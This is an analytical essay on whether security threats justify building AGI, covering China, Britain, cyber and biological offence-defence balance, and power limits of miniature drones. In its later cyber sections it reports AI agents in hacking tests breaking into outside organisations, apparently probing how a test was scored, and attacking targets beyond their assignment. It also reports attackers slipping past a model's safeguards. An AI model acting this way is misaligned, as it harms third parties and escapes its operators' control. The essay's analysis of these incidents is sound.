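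William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make a fuller version of this case in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). They describe Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI and who are exploring other routes with state support. The Chinese company DeepSeek also says it wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the same of his company. The Chinese state has great power over such firms and could take over their work in an emergency. It could also be running a secret AGI programme.

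Beijing may instead mainly want useful systems soon. The AI Plus targets measure adoption, and when Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he told officials to emphasise applications. Military purchases also seem to favour practical uses. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI from 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, and maintenance and logistics. Those contracts predate the rise of large language models, so they are better evidence of the Chinese military's buying habits than of what it is buying in 2026.

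The published evidence fits the applied reading better. It can't rule out the other, because a government could spread today's AI through its factories while also supporting a few laboratories that aim for AGI. A move towards a state AGI programme would probably leave traces, such as the government concentrating scarce chips in one place, top researchers no longer publishing, or officials taking control of a company's training runs.

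American analysts should apply the same standard to China and the United States. If Alibaba's ambitions count as proof that Beijing is pursuing AGI, then OpenAI's count as proof that Washington is. If adoption targets show that China puts applications first, then a platform that gives commercial chatbots to 3 million Pentagon personnel shows the same about the United States. Each government can cite the other's documents to justify a race while citing its own to deny that it is racing.

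### Britain: a state that studies the danger

Britain's best-known response to the security risks of AI has been to pay specialists to test other people's most capable models and warn the government about them. In 2023 it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When ministers announced the second name change, they stressed the use of AI for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, which are the dangers that Simon and Zweibelson cite as reasons to build AGI. The institute depends on companies, mostly American, for access to the models, so it can inform Britain about AGI but can't give it control over who builds it.

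## Does malicious use of AI make more general AI necessary for defence?

Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments can use strong AI too. Advocates of AGI argue that defences designed for known attacks will fail against new ones, so defenders will need systems at least as general as the attackers'. Simon states this argument briefly, claiming that a good AGI is the best protection against a bad one.

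Generous, Cook and Pruet are connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), argues that existing American defences cannot cope with AI-enabled threats by themselves, partly because they take so long to change. For example, builders started the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes ten years.

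AI could make an attacker's research much faster. Generous and colleagues estimate that a very good team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most of those ideas might be worthless, but if they are easy to check, the attacker needs only one that works.

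Their remedy is more modest than AGI. They want the national laboratories to work closely with AI companies, bring the most powerful existing models into defence, and use AI on a large scale to look for new threats. They also wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival. They make a fairly strong case for using today's models in defence. Whether it also justifies building more general models depends on who gains more from better AI, attackers or defenders, and on where attackers get their AI.

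### What researchers expected in 2018

Much of this debate goes back to a workshop held in Oxford in 2017. In the report that followed, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, looked about five years ahead and described three kinds of threat. (One of the 26 authors was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.)

- Digital threats included automated hacking and fraudulent messages tailored to each victim.
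- Physical threats included drones and other robots that attackers had turned into weapons.
- Political threats included automated surveillance of dissidents, personalised propaganda and faked video.

They worried mainly that AI would reduce the human effort that skilled work takes. A fraudster might need a day to research one rich victim and write a convincing message. If software did the research, the same fraudster could target thousands of people, including many who had not been worth researching by hand.

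In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, although 62 per cent of people surveyed at the Black Hat security conference expected one within a year. Such attacks have since happened, and convincing faked media also exists now. Generous and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions in about 15 per cent of cases, far more often than human persuaders did. The researchers didn't tell the participants about the study, so a group with worse motives could presumably do the same unnoticed. The physical attacks that Brundage and colleagues forecast are harder to attribute to AI, because the Islamic State group was already attacking from the air with cheap hobby drones when their report came out.

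The argument for defensive AGI applies, at best, to attacks from outsiders, but some political threats come from the state itself. Brundage and colleagues were most concerned about authoritarian states, and they pointed out that better AI for police work would do nothing to prevent abuse by the state. A protester whose government uses AI to find dissidents would be in more danger if that government also had AGI.

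### Why better tools can help attackers first and defenders later

In international security, the offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. If it covers half the border, an invader can walk round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. An attacker can usually find a gap when both sides have few resources, but the defender may be able to cover everything when both have plenty. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in the search for software flaws.

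Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability *p*, and defenders find and patch each one first with the same probability. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of flaws that attackers can use is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Value of *p* | Flaws attackers find | Of those, already patched | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
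| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |

A tool that raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 for both sides would nearly triple the number of usable flaws. A much better tool would bring it back down to 9. These results don't depend on how general the tool is. An advocate of AGI could take them as a reason to get past the dangerous middle range as fast as possible, but a program that could only find and patch flaws would work just as well, if it were good enough.

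Who has the tool matters even more. Only 5 flaws are usable if defenders have reached 0.9 and attackers are still at 0.5, but 45 are usable if those figures are reversed.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but people using similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for reasons like these.

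Most importantly, the model treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. Somebody still has to write a patch, and the owner of each computer has to install it. If owners install only half the patches, the number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − 0.5*p*), which gives 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5 for the three values in the table. The later advantage for defenders disappears, and at this or any lower rate of installation, every improvement in the tools that both sides share would help the attackers.

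Slow patching is a serious problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, as saying that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

### The evidence from cyberattack and cyber defence

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group had used the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps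 four to six important decisions in each operation.

The agent also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret it had stolen. Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims as it went. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence, and the company argues that the abilities that make the model dangerous also make it crucial for defence. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the model, and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is its own estimate. Still, the case is good evidence that attackers will use strong AI, though the attackers here used an ordinary commercial product well short of AGI.

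More cases have followed. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, lists a further misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 and attaches more than 30 group labels to it. The models have also become better at hacking. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models did better on its cyber tests than expected from the earlier trend.

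Defenders have made rapid progress as well. In 2016 the US research agency DARPA held a contest for programs that could attack one another and defend themselves, but the winner did badly against human experts. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that would find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers hid 63 flaws in real software for the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier) and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

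These results give the model some realistic numbers. If attackers had the same tools, they would find the same 54 flaws, and 11 would be left after the defenders had patched 43. If the attackers' discoveries were unrelated to the defenders', about 17 would be left. These figures are only a rough guide, because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones and no single team found all 54. But they suggest that defenders using such tools could be past the dangerous middle for software that gets prompt updates.

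The tools are now in use outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the finalist Theori, said AI could do in hours what used to take several people six months. He also said Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

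Even an operator who wants to patch may be unable to. Power companies and hospitals often run customised machines and can't easily check that a patch won't break them. The contest tools can help, because their makers had to build them to test patches as well as write them. Andrew Carney, who runs the programme, said his conversations with infrastructure organisations mostly end up on this subject, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A more intelligent tool for finding flaws would do little for a hospital that can't take its scanners out of service.

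AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding flaws. According to Axios, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In the model, a lead like this could reduce the number of usable flaws from 25 to 5.

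The benefit depends on which defenders get access. Brundage and colleagues expected governments and large companies to protect themselves first, leaving small firms, poorer states and individuals exposed. Restricted access could easily widen that gap. Some of the DARPA finalists say their open-source tools are similarly effective and much cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, another finalist, warned that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude without realising it and get little useful information. He and Nighswander work for competitors of the big AI companies, and the article includes no side-by-side test.

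### Why biology is different

A software company can fix a flaw with a few lines of code and copy the fix to every computer at almost no cost. Protecting people with a new vaccine takes longer. Health workers first have to notice an outbreak and identify the pathogen. Scientists then have to design a vaccine and test it on people, and factories have to make enough doses for everyone who needs one. The pathogen keeps spreading during all of these steps, and an outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

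AI has already made some of this work much faster. In an international competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy for the most complex ones rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold soon achieved an accuracy that, Generous and colleagues calculate, would have taken until the 2070s to reach at that pace. But AlphaFold is a narrow system that predicts the structures of molecules and could not plan a vaccination campaign.

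Suppose, using invented figures, that a vaccine takes 60 days to design, 150 to test, and 180 to make and distribute, or 390 days in total. If an AGI designed it in one day, the total would still be 331 days, only 15 per cent less. An AGI might also plan better trials and run factories more efficiently, which could save more time, but it would still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fell ill.

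Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this kind of delay that biology favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future research, but their reasoning suggests the same conclusion. In their model of software, defenders eventually catch up because a program has a limited number of flaws and a patch closes each one for good. Nobody can list every possible pathogen and prepare a vaccine for each, so defenders might never cover them all, even if both sides invest more.

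It is less clear how much AI helps attackers with biology today. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with a chemical weapon in 1995. They fear that a similar group with AI could do far worse, and they report that some models without biological safeguards have already outscored experts on virology tests. But a high score on these tests doesn't prove that a model can help someone work successfully in a laboratory.

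The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either language models from mid-2025 or only the internet. Very few people in either group completed the full set of tasks, and those with the models did not do so significantly more often.

That is somewhat reassuring but not conclusive. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested beginners, and a trained biologist might know much better what to ask and how to recognise a bad answer. Above all, the models were more than a year old by late 2026, and no comparable result for newer ones appears to be public.

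If later models do help attackers, the slow pace of vaccines is a reason to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. It is a much weaker reason to build AGI for defence, since an AGI would speed up the attacker's design work as well as the defender's.

### Is the argument circular?

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the attackers used a powerful model that an American company had built, instead of having to build their own. If attackers rent, steal or copy the defenders' systems, building more general systems for defence also makes attacks more dangerous, and those attacks become the reason to build the next system.

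Free models that anyone can download create a similar problem after a delay. Generous and colleagues say these models are not far behind the companies' best. If they take 270 days to catch up, a company that builds a much better flaw-finder today has 270 days to use it before attackers have something similar. That is plenty of time for an organisation that patches in 60 to 90 days, but a hospital that takes 491 days would still be exposed for more than seven months after the attackers caught up.

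The argument isn't circular if a hostile state builds AGI independently, because defenders could not remove that threat by choosing not to build AGI themselves. But the case for building AGI then rests on rivalry between states, and the threat from terrorists and criminals adds little to it.

The main proposal from Generous and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. They want AI to search for new threats on a large scale, because nobody has a theory that predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover. The search would be useful for warning, but every success would also produce a workable new threat that somebody could steal. Los Alamos has long experience of keeping secrets, but a Soviet spy there passed on details of the first plutonium bomb in the 1940s.

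Developers' own agents can also cause harm when nobody intends it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, said the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

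Both companies were testing the kind of ability that a defensive AGI would need, and the models used it on outsiders without any criminal or terrorist misusing the systems. The models were supposed to hack something in these tests, so the incidents don't show how often an agent would hack outsiders in ordinary work.

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, in an AI Security Institute simulation, an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3 per cent. Two models are too few to establish a trend. But if more capable agents do exceed their instructions more often, a state that built an AGI to protect its networks would also need to prevent the AGI from harming them.

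None of this makes today's models disappear. Attackers already have some of them, so defenders have a good reason to use them too.

### What could defenders use instead?

A defender doesn't always need to be as clever as the attacker. A software patch closes a flaw to every attacker, including those the programmer never imagined. Brundage and colleagues give spam filters as another example. A company can use data from all its users to improve one filter, which then protects millions of people who don't know how it works. Many good defences remove an opportunity without having to predict who will try to use it, which weakens the claim that defenders need systems at least as general as the attackers'.

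Specialised tools can do much of this work, though they aren't all narrow AI. *SoK* (2026), a study of the DARPA contest, describes the contest's systems as fully autonomous and built around large language models. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says that such models are especially useful for errors in a program's logic, which older software would not recognise as errors. So the contest is evidence that general-purpose models improve defence. But a tool that reads code, proposes a patch and tests it has a limited job, and its owners can check the result. They don't need to let it act freely on a network or teach it military strategy.

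Developers can also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts too, as Anthropic did in 2025, but by then the attackers had already got past Claude's safeguards. Generous and colleagues call such protections "notoriously brittle", and American rules can't control what foreign developers release. Safeguards will probably stop careless or unskilled attackers more reliably than a government's hackers.

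Hendrycks and colleagues would share a technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they want governments to track advanced chips, companies to protect their models from theft, and developers to block malicious use. They compare this last measure with the checks some suppliers of custom-made DNA already use to detect and refuse orders for known pathogens.

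Their rule fits biology fairly well. It is harder to apply to software, because the same tool for finding flaws could favour defenders of a web browser that updates every few weeks and attackers of a power station that hasn't changed its software in ten years. A government might therefore have to restrict the tool until the power station had updated its software, even though the browser's makers would benefit from having it at once.

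Some officials would go further and restrict AGI itself. In March 2025 about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop that the Canadian government helped to run. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, summarise the workshop's recommendations, which include limiting AI that could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, making digital systems harder to break into, controlling access to tools for biological synthesis, and improving detection of new pathogens. They also recommend preventing anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process has judged its risks tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota start from much the same fear of misuse as Simon and Zweibelson but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their plan needs rival powers to cooperate, so it faces the difficulties of checking that nobody cheats.

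An advocate of AGI could fairly reply that each of these measures deals with dangers people already understand. Somebody might invent a kind of attack that no patch, filter or vaccine programme covers, and it might spread too fast for human experts to understand it. A very general system could be valuable in that situation, but only if it was already connected to the systems under attack and its owners trusted it to act quickly. Its own mistakes would also do the most damage under those conditions.

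Stronger infrastructure helps against both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. A water company can replace software that no longer receives updates, keep manual controls, and separate its pumps from the internet. A health service can keep spare vaccine factories ready and monitor for unusual outbreaks, whatever their cause. These measures also become more valuable as AI improves. In the example of 100 flaws, if owners install every patch instead of half, the number of usable flaws falls from 37.5 to 25 when *p* is 0.5, and from 49.5 to 9 when *p* is 0.9.

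The difficulty is getting someone to pay. Generous and colleagues note that governments have always been reluctant to spend scarce money on threats that may never appear. Companies can have even less reason to act, because when a firm loses its customers' data, much of the harm falls on the customers, who can't fix the firm's computers themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018 that regulation might be needed to correct this. A rule that made hospitals patch their software within 90 days, and gave them the money to do it, would protect them from many attackers whether or not anyone built AGI.

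## How much intelligence can a miniature robot or aircraft carry?

With present hardware, a 30-gram aircraft can carry a small neural network that steers it around obstacles. Even a small language model would strain the aircraft's hardware, and the models that people compare with AGI run in data centres. If very small machines need general intelligence, as the fourth argument for AGI claims, that intelligence will for now have to run elsewhere and reach them over a communications link.

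### Why small aircraft have little power to spare

A hovering aircraft stays up by pushing air downwards. If its rotors wasted nothing, the power it needed would be

P = T^1.5 / √(2ρA)

where P is the power in watts, T is the thrust in newtons, ρ is the density of air (about 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre at sea level) and A is the total area that the rotors sweep, in square metres. A large rotor needs less power than a small one for the same thrust, because it moves more air more slowly. Doubling the area cuts the ideal power by about 29 per cent.

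The Crazyflie, a 27-gram aircraft with four rotors, is the standard research machine at this size. To hover, it needs a thrust of 0.027 × 9.81 = 0.265 newtons. If each rotor has a radius of 23 millimetres, the four together sweep 0.00665 square metres, and the ideal power is

P = 0.265^1.5 / √(2 × 1.225 × 0.00665) ≈ 1.1 watts.

Palossi, Loquercio and colleagues (*A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones*, 2018) calculated from the real aircraft's battery and seven-minute flight time that it draws 7.6 watts. The rotors take about 7.3 watts of this, nearly seven times the ideal figure. Most of the difference is lost in the motors and in the drag of the air on the blades.

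Wings and rotors become less efficient as they shrink, which helps explain why small aircraft have such short flights. Halving the length of every part of an aircraft cuts its weight and battery energy to an eighth and, by the formula, its ideal hover power to about an eleventh. Without the loss of efficiency, it would therefore fly 40 per cent longer. Zango and Lan (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, compare the air around such small wings to syrup, because its viscosity affects them so strongly. They report flights of minutes for rotor aircraft under 50 grams and seconds for flapping-wing prototypes.

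The battery also has to run the sensors, radio and processor. Palossi and colleagues cite a rule from the Harvard roboticist Robert Wood and his colleagues, in which the propellers of a small aircraft take 86 per cent of the power, basic flight control takes 9 per cent, and 5 per cent is left for other computing. Applied to typical aircraft, the rule gives these budgets:

| Class of aircraft | Typical mass | Total power | Power for computing (5%) |
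|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 kg or more | 100 W or more | 5 W or more |
| Micro | about 500 g | about 50 W | 2.5 W |
| Nano | about 10 g | about 5 W | 250 mW |
| Pico | 1 g or less | about 100 mW | 5 mW |

A computer's weight can reduce flight time more than its electricity use does. When Palossi and colleagues attached a 5-gram computing board to a Crazyflie and left it switched off, the flight time fell from 440 seconds to 350. The hover formula predicts almost the same drop, to about 340. Switching the board on shortened the flight by only another 10 seconds.

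Weight also limits what the aircraft can sense. According to Zango and Lan, aircraft of this class can carry less than 15 grams, which rules out the laser scanners that larger drones use to measure distance. Most rely on a single camera, partly because the frame is too narrow to hold two cameras far enough apart to judge depth well.

### A navigation network and a language model

The board that Palossi and colleagues built runs PULP-DroNet, a network that takes a greyscale image from the camera and produces a steering angle and a probability of collision. The aircraft turns according to the angle and slows as the probability rises, without a map or a plan. Each image takes about 41 million multiplications, and the whole board, including the camera, uses 64 milliwatts at 6 images a second or up to 284 milliwatts at 18.

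To test its reactions, the team flew the aircraft by hand at 4 metres a second and made an obstacle appear 4 metres ahead. They ran the recorded images through the network afterwards, to avoid damaging the aircraft. The network gave the stop signal in time at 10 images a second, but not at 5. The 64-milliwatt setting may therefore be too slow for flight at that speed. Even the faster setting uses less than 4 per cent of the aircraft's power.

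A language model needs much more memory. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor normally must read all the model's parameters. One billion parameters at 4 bits each take half a gigabyte. At 10 tokens a second, the processor reads 5 gigabytes, or 40 billion bits, every second. If reading each bit uses 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), memory reads alone use 0.4 watts.

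Published estimates for mobile memory fall both above and below 10 picojoules per bit. *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 6.6, which would lower the total to 0.26 watts, and *Tessera* (2026) uses about 15, which would raise it to 0.6 watts.

A real device uses more power than its memory alone. *T-MAN* (2025) measured a phone running a two-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bits per parameter, which also comes to about half a gigabyte. The phone drew 4.9 watts and used about 0.1 joules per token. At 10 tokens a second, it would average about 1 watt if it used no power between tokens.

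One watt would add 13 per cent to the Crazyflie's power use. By the hover formula, that is about the same as carrying another 2.4 grams, so power use alone doesn't rule out a small language model. The hardware is a bigger problem. The processor on the PULP-DroNet board supports only 16 megabytes of external memory, about a thirtieth of what the model needs, and reads it at 333 megabytes a second. Even if the model fitted, each token would take a second and a half to generate. *CD-PIM* (2026) lists a memory speed of 51.2 gigabytes a second for an iPhone 15 Pro, about 150 times faster. If a phone's processor and memory, with their circuit board and cooling, added 10 grams, the Crazyflie's flight time would fall from 440 seconds to about 275, without counting the power needed to run the model.

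This weight would not give the aircraft much general intelligence. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei et al., 2026) tested eight models on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, a phone more than twice as heavy as the largest machines considered here. Models of up to about three billion parameters ran fast enough for conversation, but those with eight or nine billion took well over 10 seconds to give a short answer. Cheaper phones couldn't run the models reliably because they lacked memory and overheated.

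Ten tokens a second is also too slow for avoiding collisions. Palossi and colleagues calculated that a Crazyflie travelling at 4 metres a second needs at least 0.4 seconds to stop, enough time for only four tokens. A language model could help choose which room to search, but a faster system would have to steer the aircraft through the door.

These limits will probably loosen. Engineers can store models in fewer bits, though the models tested in *Any-Rate* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) kept only 69 per cent of their original accuracy at 2 bits per parameter. More memory on the processor would also help. In the *LLMET* simulations of small devices, it saved up to 30 per cent of the energy used to generate each token. Neither gain would be nearly enough for a much larger model. A trillion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits and read in full for every token, would need 400 watts for memory alone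 at the same speed. Some models save power by using only part of their parameters for each token, but the aircraft would still have to store all 500 gigabytes on board.

### What engineers have built

DARPA began its Nano Air Vehicle programme in the 2000s to find out whether an aircraft of about 10 grams could fly usefully indoors. The best-known result was AeroVironment's Nano Hummingbird of 2011, a flapping-wing aircraft with a camera. It weighed 19 grams and could hover for eight minutes, but a pilot flew it by remote control.

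The Black Hornet, a tiny helicopter for infantry reconnaissance, is in regular military use. According to Army Technology, its maker, Teledyne FLIR, has supplied more than 20,000 systems to forces in over 40 countries, and some are flying in Ukraine. The US Army has ordered more than $125 million worth since 2018. The third version weighs about 30 grams and can fly for 25 minutes, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Teledyne FLIR's product page, *Black Hornet® 4 PRS*, says the fourth weighs 70 grams, can fly for more than 30 minutes, and can avoid obstacles and operate without satellite navigation.

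The biggest changes between those two versions were in sensors and processing, according to Shephard Media's *Black Hornet 4 nano-UAS described as the previous version 'on steroids'*. The added capability came with more than twice the weight. The helicopter's single large rotor, 190 millimetres across, makes that weight easier to carry. The helicopter's ideal hover power is about 2.2 watts, twice the Crazyflie's, although it weighs more than two and a half times as much. An aircraft of this size could be the first in the miniature range to carry a small language model, although the model would shorten its flights.

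Harvard's RoboBee is far smaller, at about 80 milligrams, and beats its wings with materials that bend when a voltage is applied. Most versions have flown on a tether that supplied power. In 2019 Noah Jafferis and colleagues flew a heavier version with solar cells and no tether, but its flights lasted less than a second and needed light several times brighter than sunlight.

On 20 June 2025 the Chinese military television channel CCTV-7 showed a mosquito-like drone from the National University of Defence Technology. The university student who presented it said such robots suit reconnaissance and special missions, Euronews reported in *China unveils tiny spy drone that looks like a mosquito* (2025). The drone is about 2 centimetres long and weighs at most 0.3 grams, according to TVB News' *China's National University of Defence Technology develops robotic mosquito* (2025). Army Recognition's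 *China Reveals Bionic Microdrone with AI and Radar-Evading Tech for Covert Surveillance* calls it a prototype. To Vima's *China develops a fly sized drone for spying and covert ops* gives a flight time of one to three minutes but cites no test.

By a rough calculation, such a drone could support very little computing. The Crazyflie's battery holds about 3,200 joules. A 0.3-gram drone with equally good batteries making up the same share of its weight would have about 36 joules. At the phone's rate of 0.1 joules per token, a language model would use all of that in about 350 tokens, leaving no energy for flight. To spy on a secured site, the drone would also need a camera or microphone and a way to get the recordings out, and no public test appears to show that the Chinese drone can do this.

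The smallest machines avoid the battery problem by taking power from light. *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes robots from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan that carry their own computers. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025), each measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, can work for months and costs about a penny. A solid piece of silicon that size would weigh about seven millionths of a gram.

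These robots swim and cannot fly. Pulses of light power and program them, and each robot has its own address, so researchers can give different robots different jobs. Electronics360 reports that a robot signals the temperature by wiggling in a pattern that researchers read through a microscope. For now the robots work only in carefully prepared laboratory conditions, according to The University Network's *World's Smallest Programmable Robots Could Transform Medicine*. They are autonomous in that they measure something and respond to it without outside control, which is far simpler than finding a target in a city.

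| Machine | Mass | Endurance | Who or what controls it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hornet 3 | about 30 g | 25 minutes | Operator, by radio | In military service |
| Black Hornet 4 | 70 g | over 30 minutes | Operator, with onboard obstacle avoidance | In military service |
| Nano Hummingbird | 19 g | 8 minutes | Pilot, by radio | Demonstration, 2011 |
| Crazyflie with PULP-DroNet | about 32 g | under 6 minutes | Onboard network steers and brakes | Research demonstration, 2018 |
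| RoboBee | about 80 mg | Under a second without a tether | Mostly outside computers | Laboratory demonstration |
| Chinese mosquito-like drone | 0.3 g or less | No published test | Not published | Prototype shown on television, 2025 |
| Pennsylvania–Michigan robots | millionths of a gram | Months, under light | Simple onboard programs | Laboratory demonstration, 2025 |

People still direct the machines in service, which are much heavier than the ones reported in the news. The insect-sized saboteurs that Gubrud imagined in 1997 would need the endurance of a Black Hornet in a body at most a hundredth of its weight, along with tools to do damage.

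### What narrow AI can already do at this size

Insects have tiny brains but can fly through cluttered places, so engineers have copied some of their methods. When a bee flies forward, nearby leaves sweep across its view faster than distant trees. This apparent movement, or optical flow, lets a robot judge roughly how fast it is moving and what it is about to hit, without building a detailed map. Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology and his colleagues made the general case for such shortcuts in *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots* (2022).

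*Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (2024), by Tom van Dijk, Christophe De Wagter and De Croon, describes a 56-gram drone that can find its way home. The drone stores a few simplified views on the way out. On the way back it estimates how far it has flown, then corrects its position by moving until the scene matches a stored view. It used 0.65 kilobytes of memory to store routes of up to 100 metres. A language model's description of the building would not help the drone fly back through it.

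Flight control can take similarly little computing power. Zango and Lan describe work by Stroobants and colleagues, who used a spiking neural network, in which artificial neurons send brief pulses like those in a brain, to keep a drone level. The network ran on an ordinary small processor and updated its commands 500 times a second. *Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs* (2024) introduced smaller successors to the navigation network PULP-DroNet that were better at avoiding stationary obstacles. The researchers trained them on 66,000 images they had collected with a nano-drone.

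With a bigger computer, narrow AI can fly a drone fast enough to beat human champions. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues in Zurich reported that their system, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). In April 2025 a drone from Delft with a single forward-facing camera won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against former world champions.

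Racing drones are much larger than the machines in this section. Swift's drone weighed about 870 grams and carried a Jetson TX2 computer, which uses 7.5 watts by Zango and Lan's figures, about as much as an entire Crazyflie uses in flight. Racing also suited training, much as Go suited AlphaGo, because the course stayed the same, the fastest drone won, and Swift could practise in an accurate simulator. A drone searching a damaged building would have none of these advantages. Simulators are also less reliable for very small aircraft, because gusts and motor vibrations that would barely affect a large drone can throw a tiny one off course.

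Narrow AI already handles much of the flying that a miniature aircraft needs, even in some situations its designers did not specify. DroNet learned from pictures taken on streets, yet its full-sized version also worked in indoor corridors. But it learned only where to steer and when to slow down. If the aircraft found an unconscious person behind a half-open door, the network could avoid hitting the person or the door, but it could not decide whether to call for help or look for someone else.

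### Running the intelligence somewhere else

An aircraft can get help with that decision by sending what it sees to a larger computer. This is called offboard intelligence, whereas onboard intelligence runs on the machine itself. A general-purpose model in a vehicle or data centre could examine the picture of the doorway and send back an instruction. In principle an AGI could do the same, and the aircraft would not have to carry the computer that runs it.

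Palossi and colleagues list four drawbacks of controlling the aircraft from a remote computer: delay, limited range, interference and the power needed to send video. The radio signal takes only about 10 millionths of a second to travel 3 kilometres, but compressing the video, sending it and waiting for the computer take much longer. If the whole process took 0.3 seconds, an aircraft flying at 4 metres a second would travel 1.2 metres before the command to brake arrived. It would need another 0.7 metres to stop, so it could not safely fly that fast indoors unless it could see at least about 2 metres ahead.

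An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A miniature aircraft's signal is fairly easy to drown out because its battery can't power a strong transmitter. If the link fails, the aircraft has to land, return or carry on with its onboard program. ASDNews' *Teledyne FLIR Defense Unveils Multiple Upgrades to Black Hornet 4 Nano-Drone* (2025) reports an upgrade that gives the Black Hornet 50 per cent more communications range, which lets its operators stay further away, though they still depend on the link.

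Transmitting can also give the aircraft away. Two receivers in different places can each find the direction of a signal, and the aircraft is where the two lines cross. The same method can locate an operator who transmits commands. This is a serious drawback for a spy drone that relies mainly on going unnoticed.

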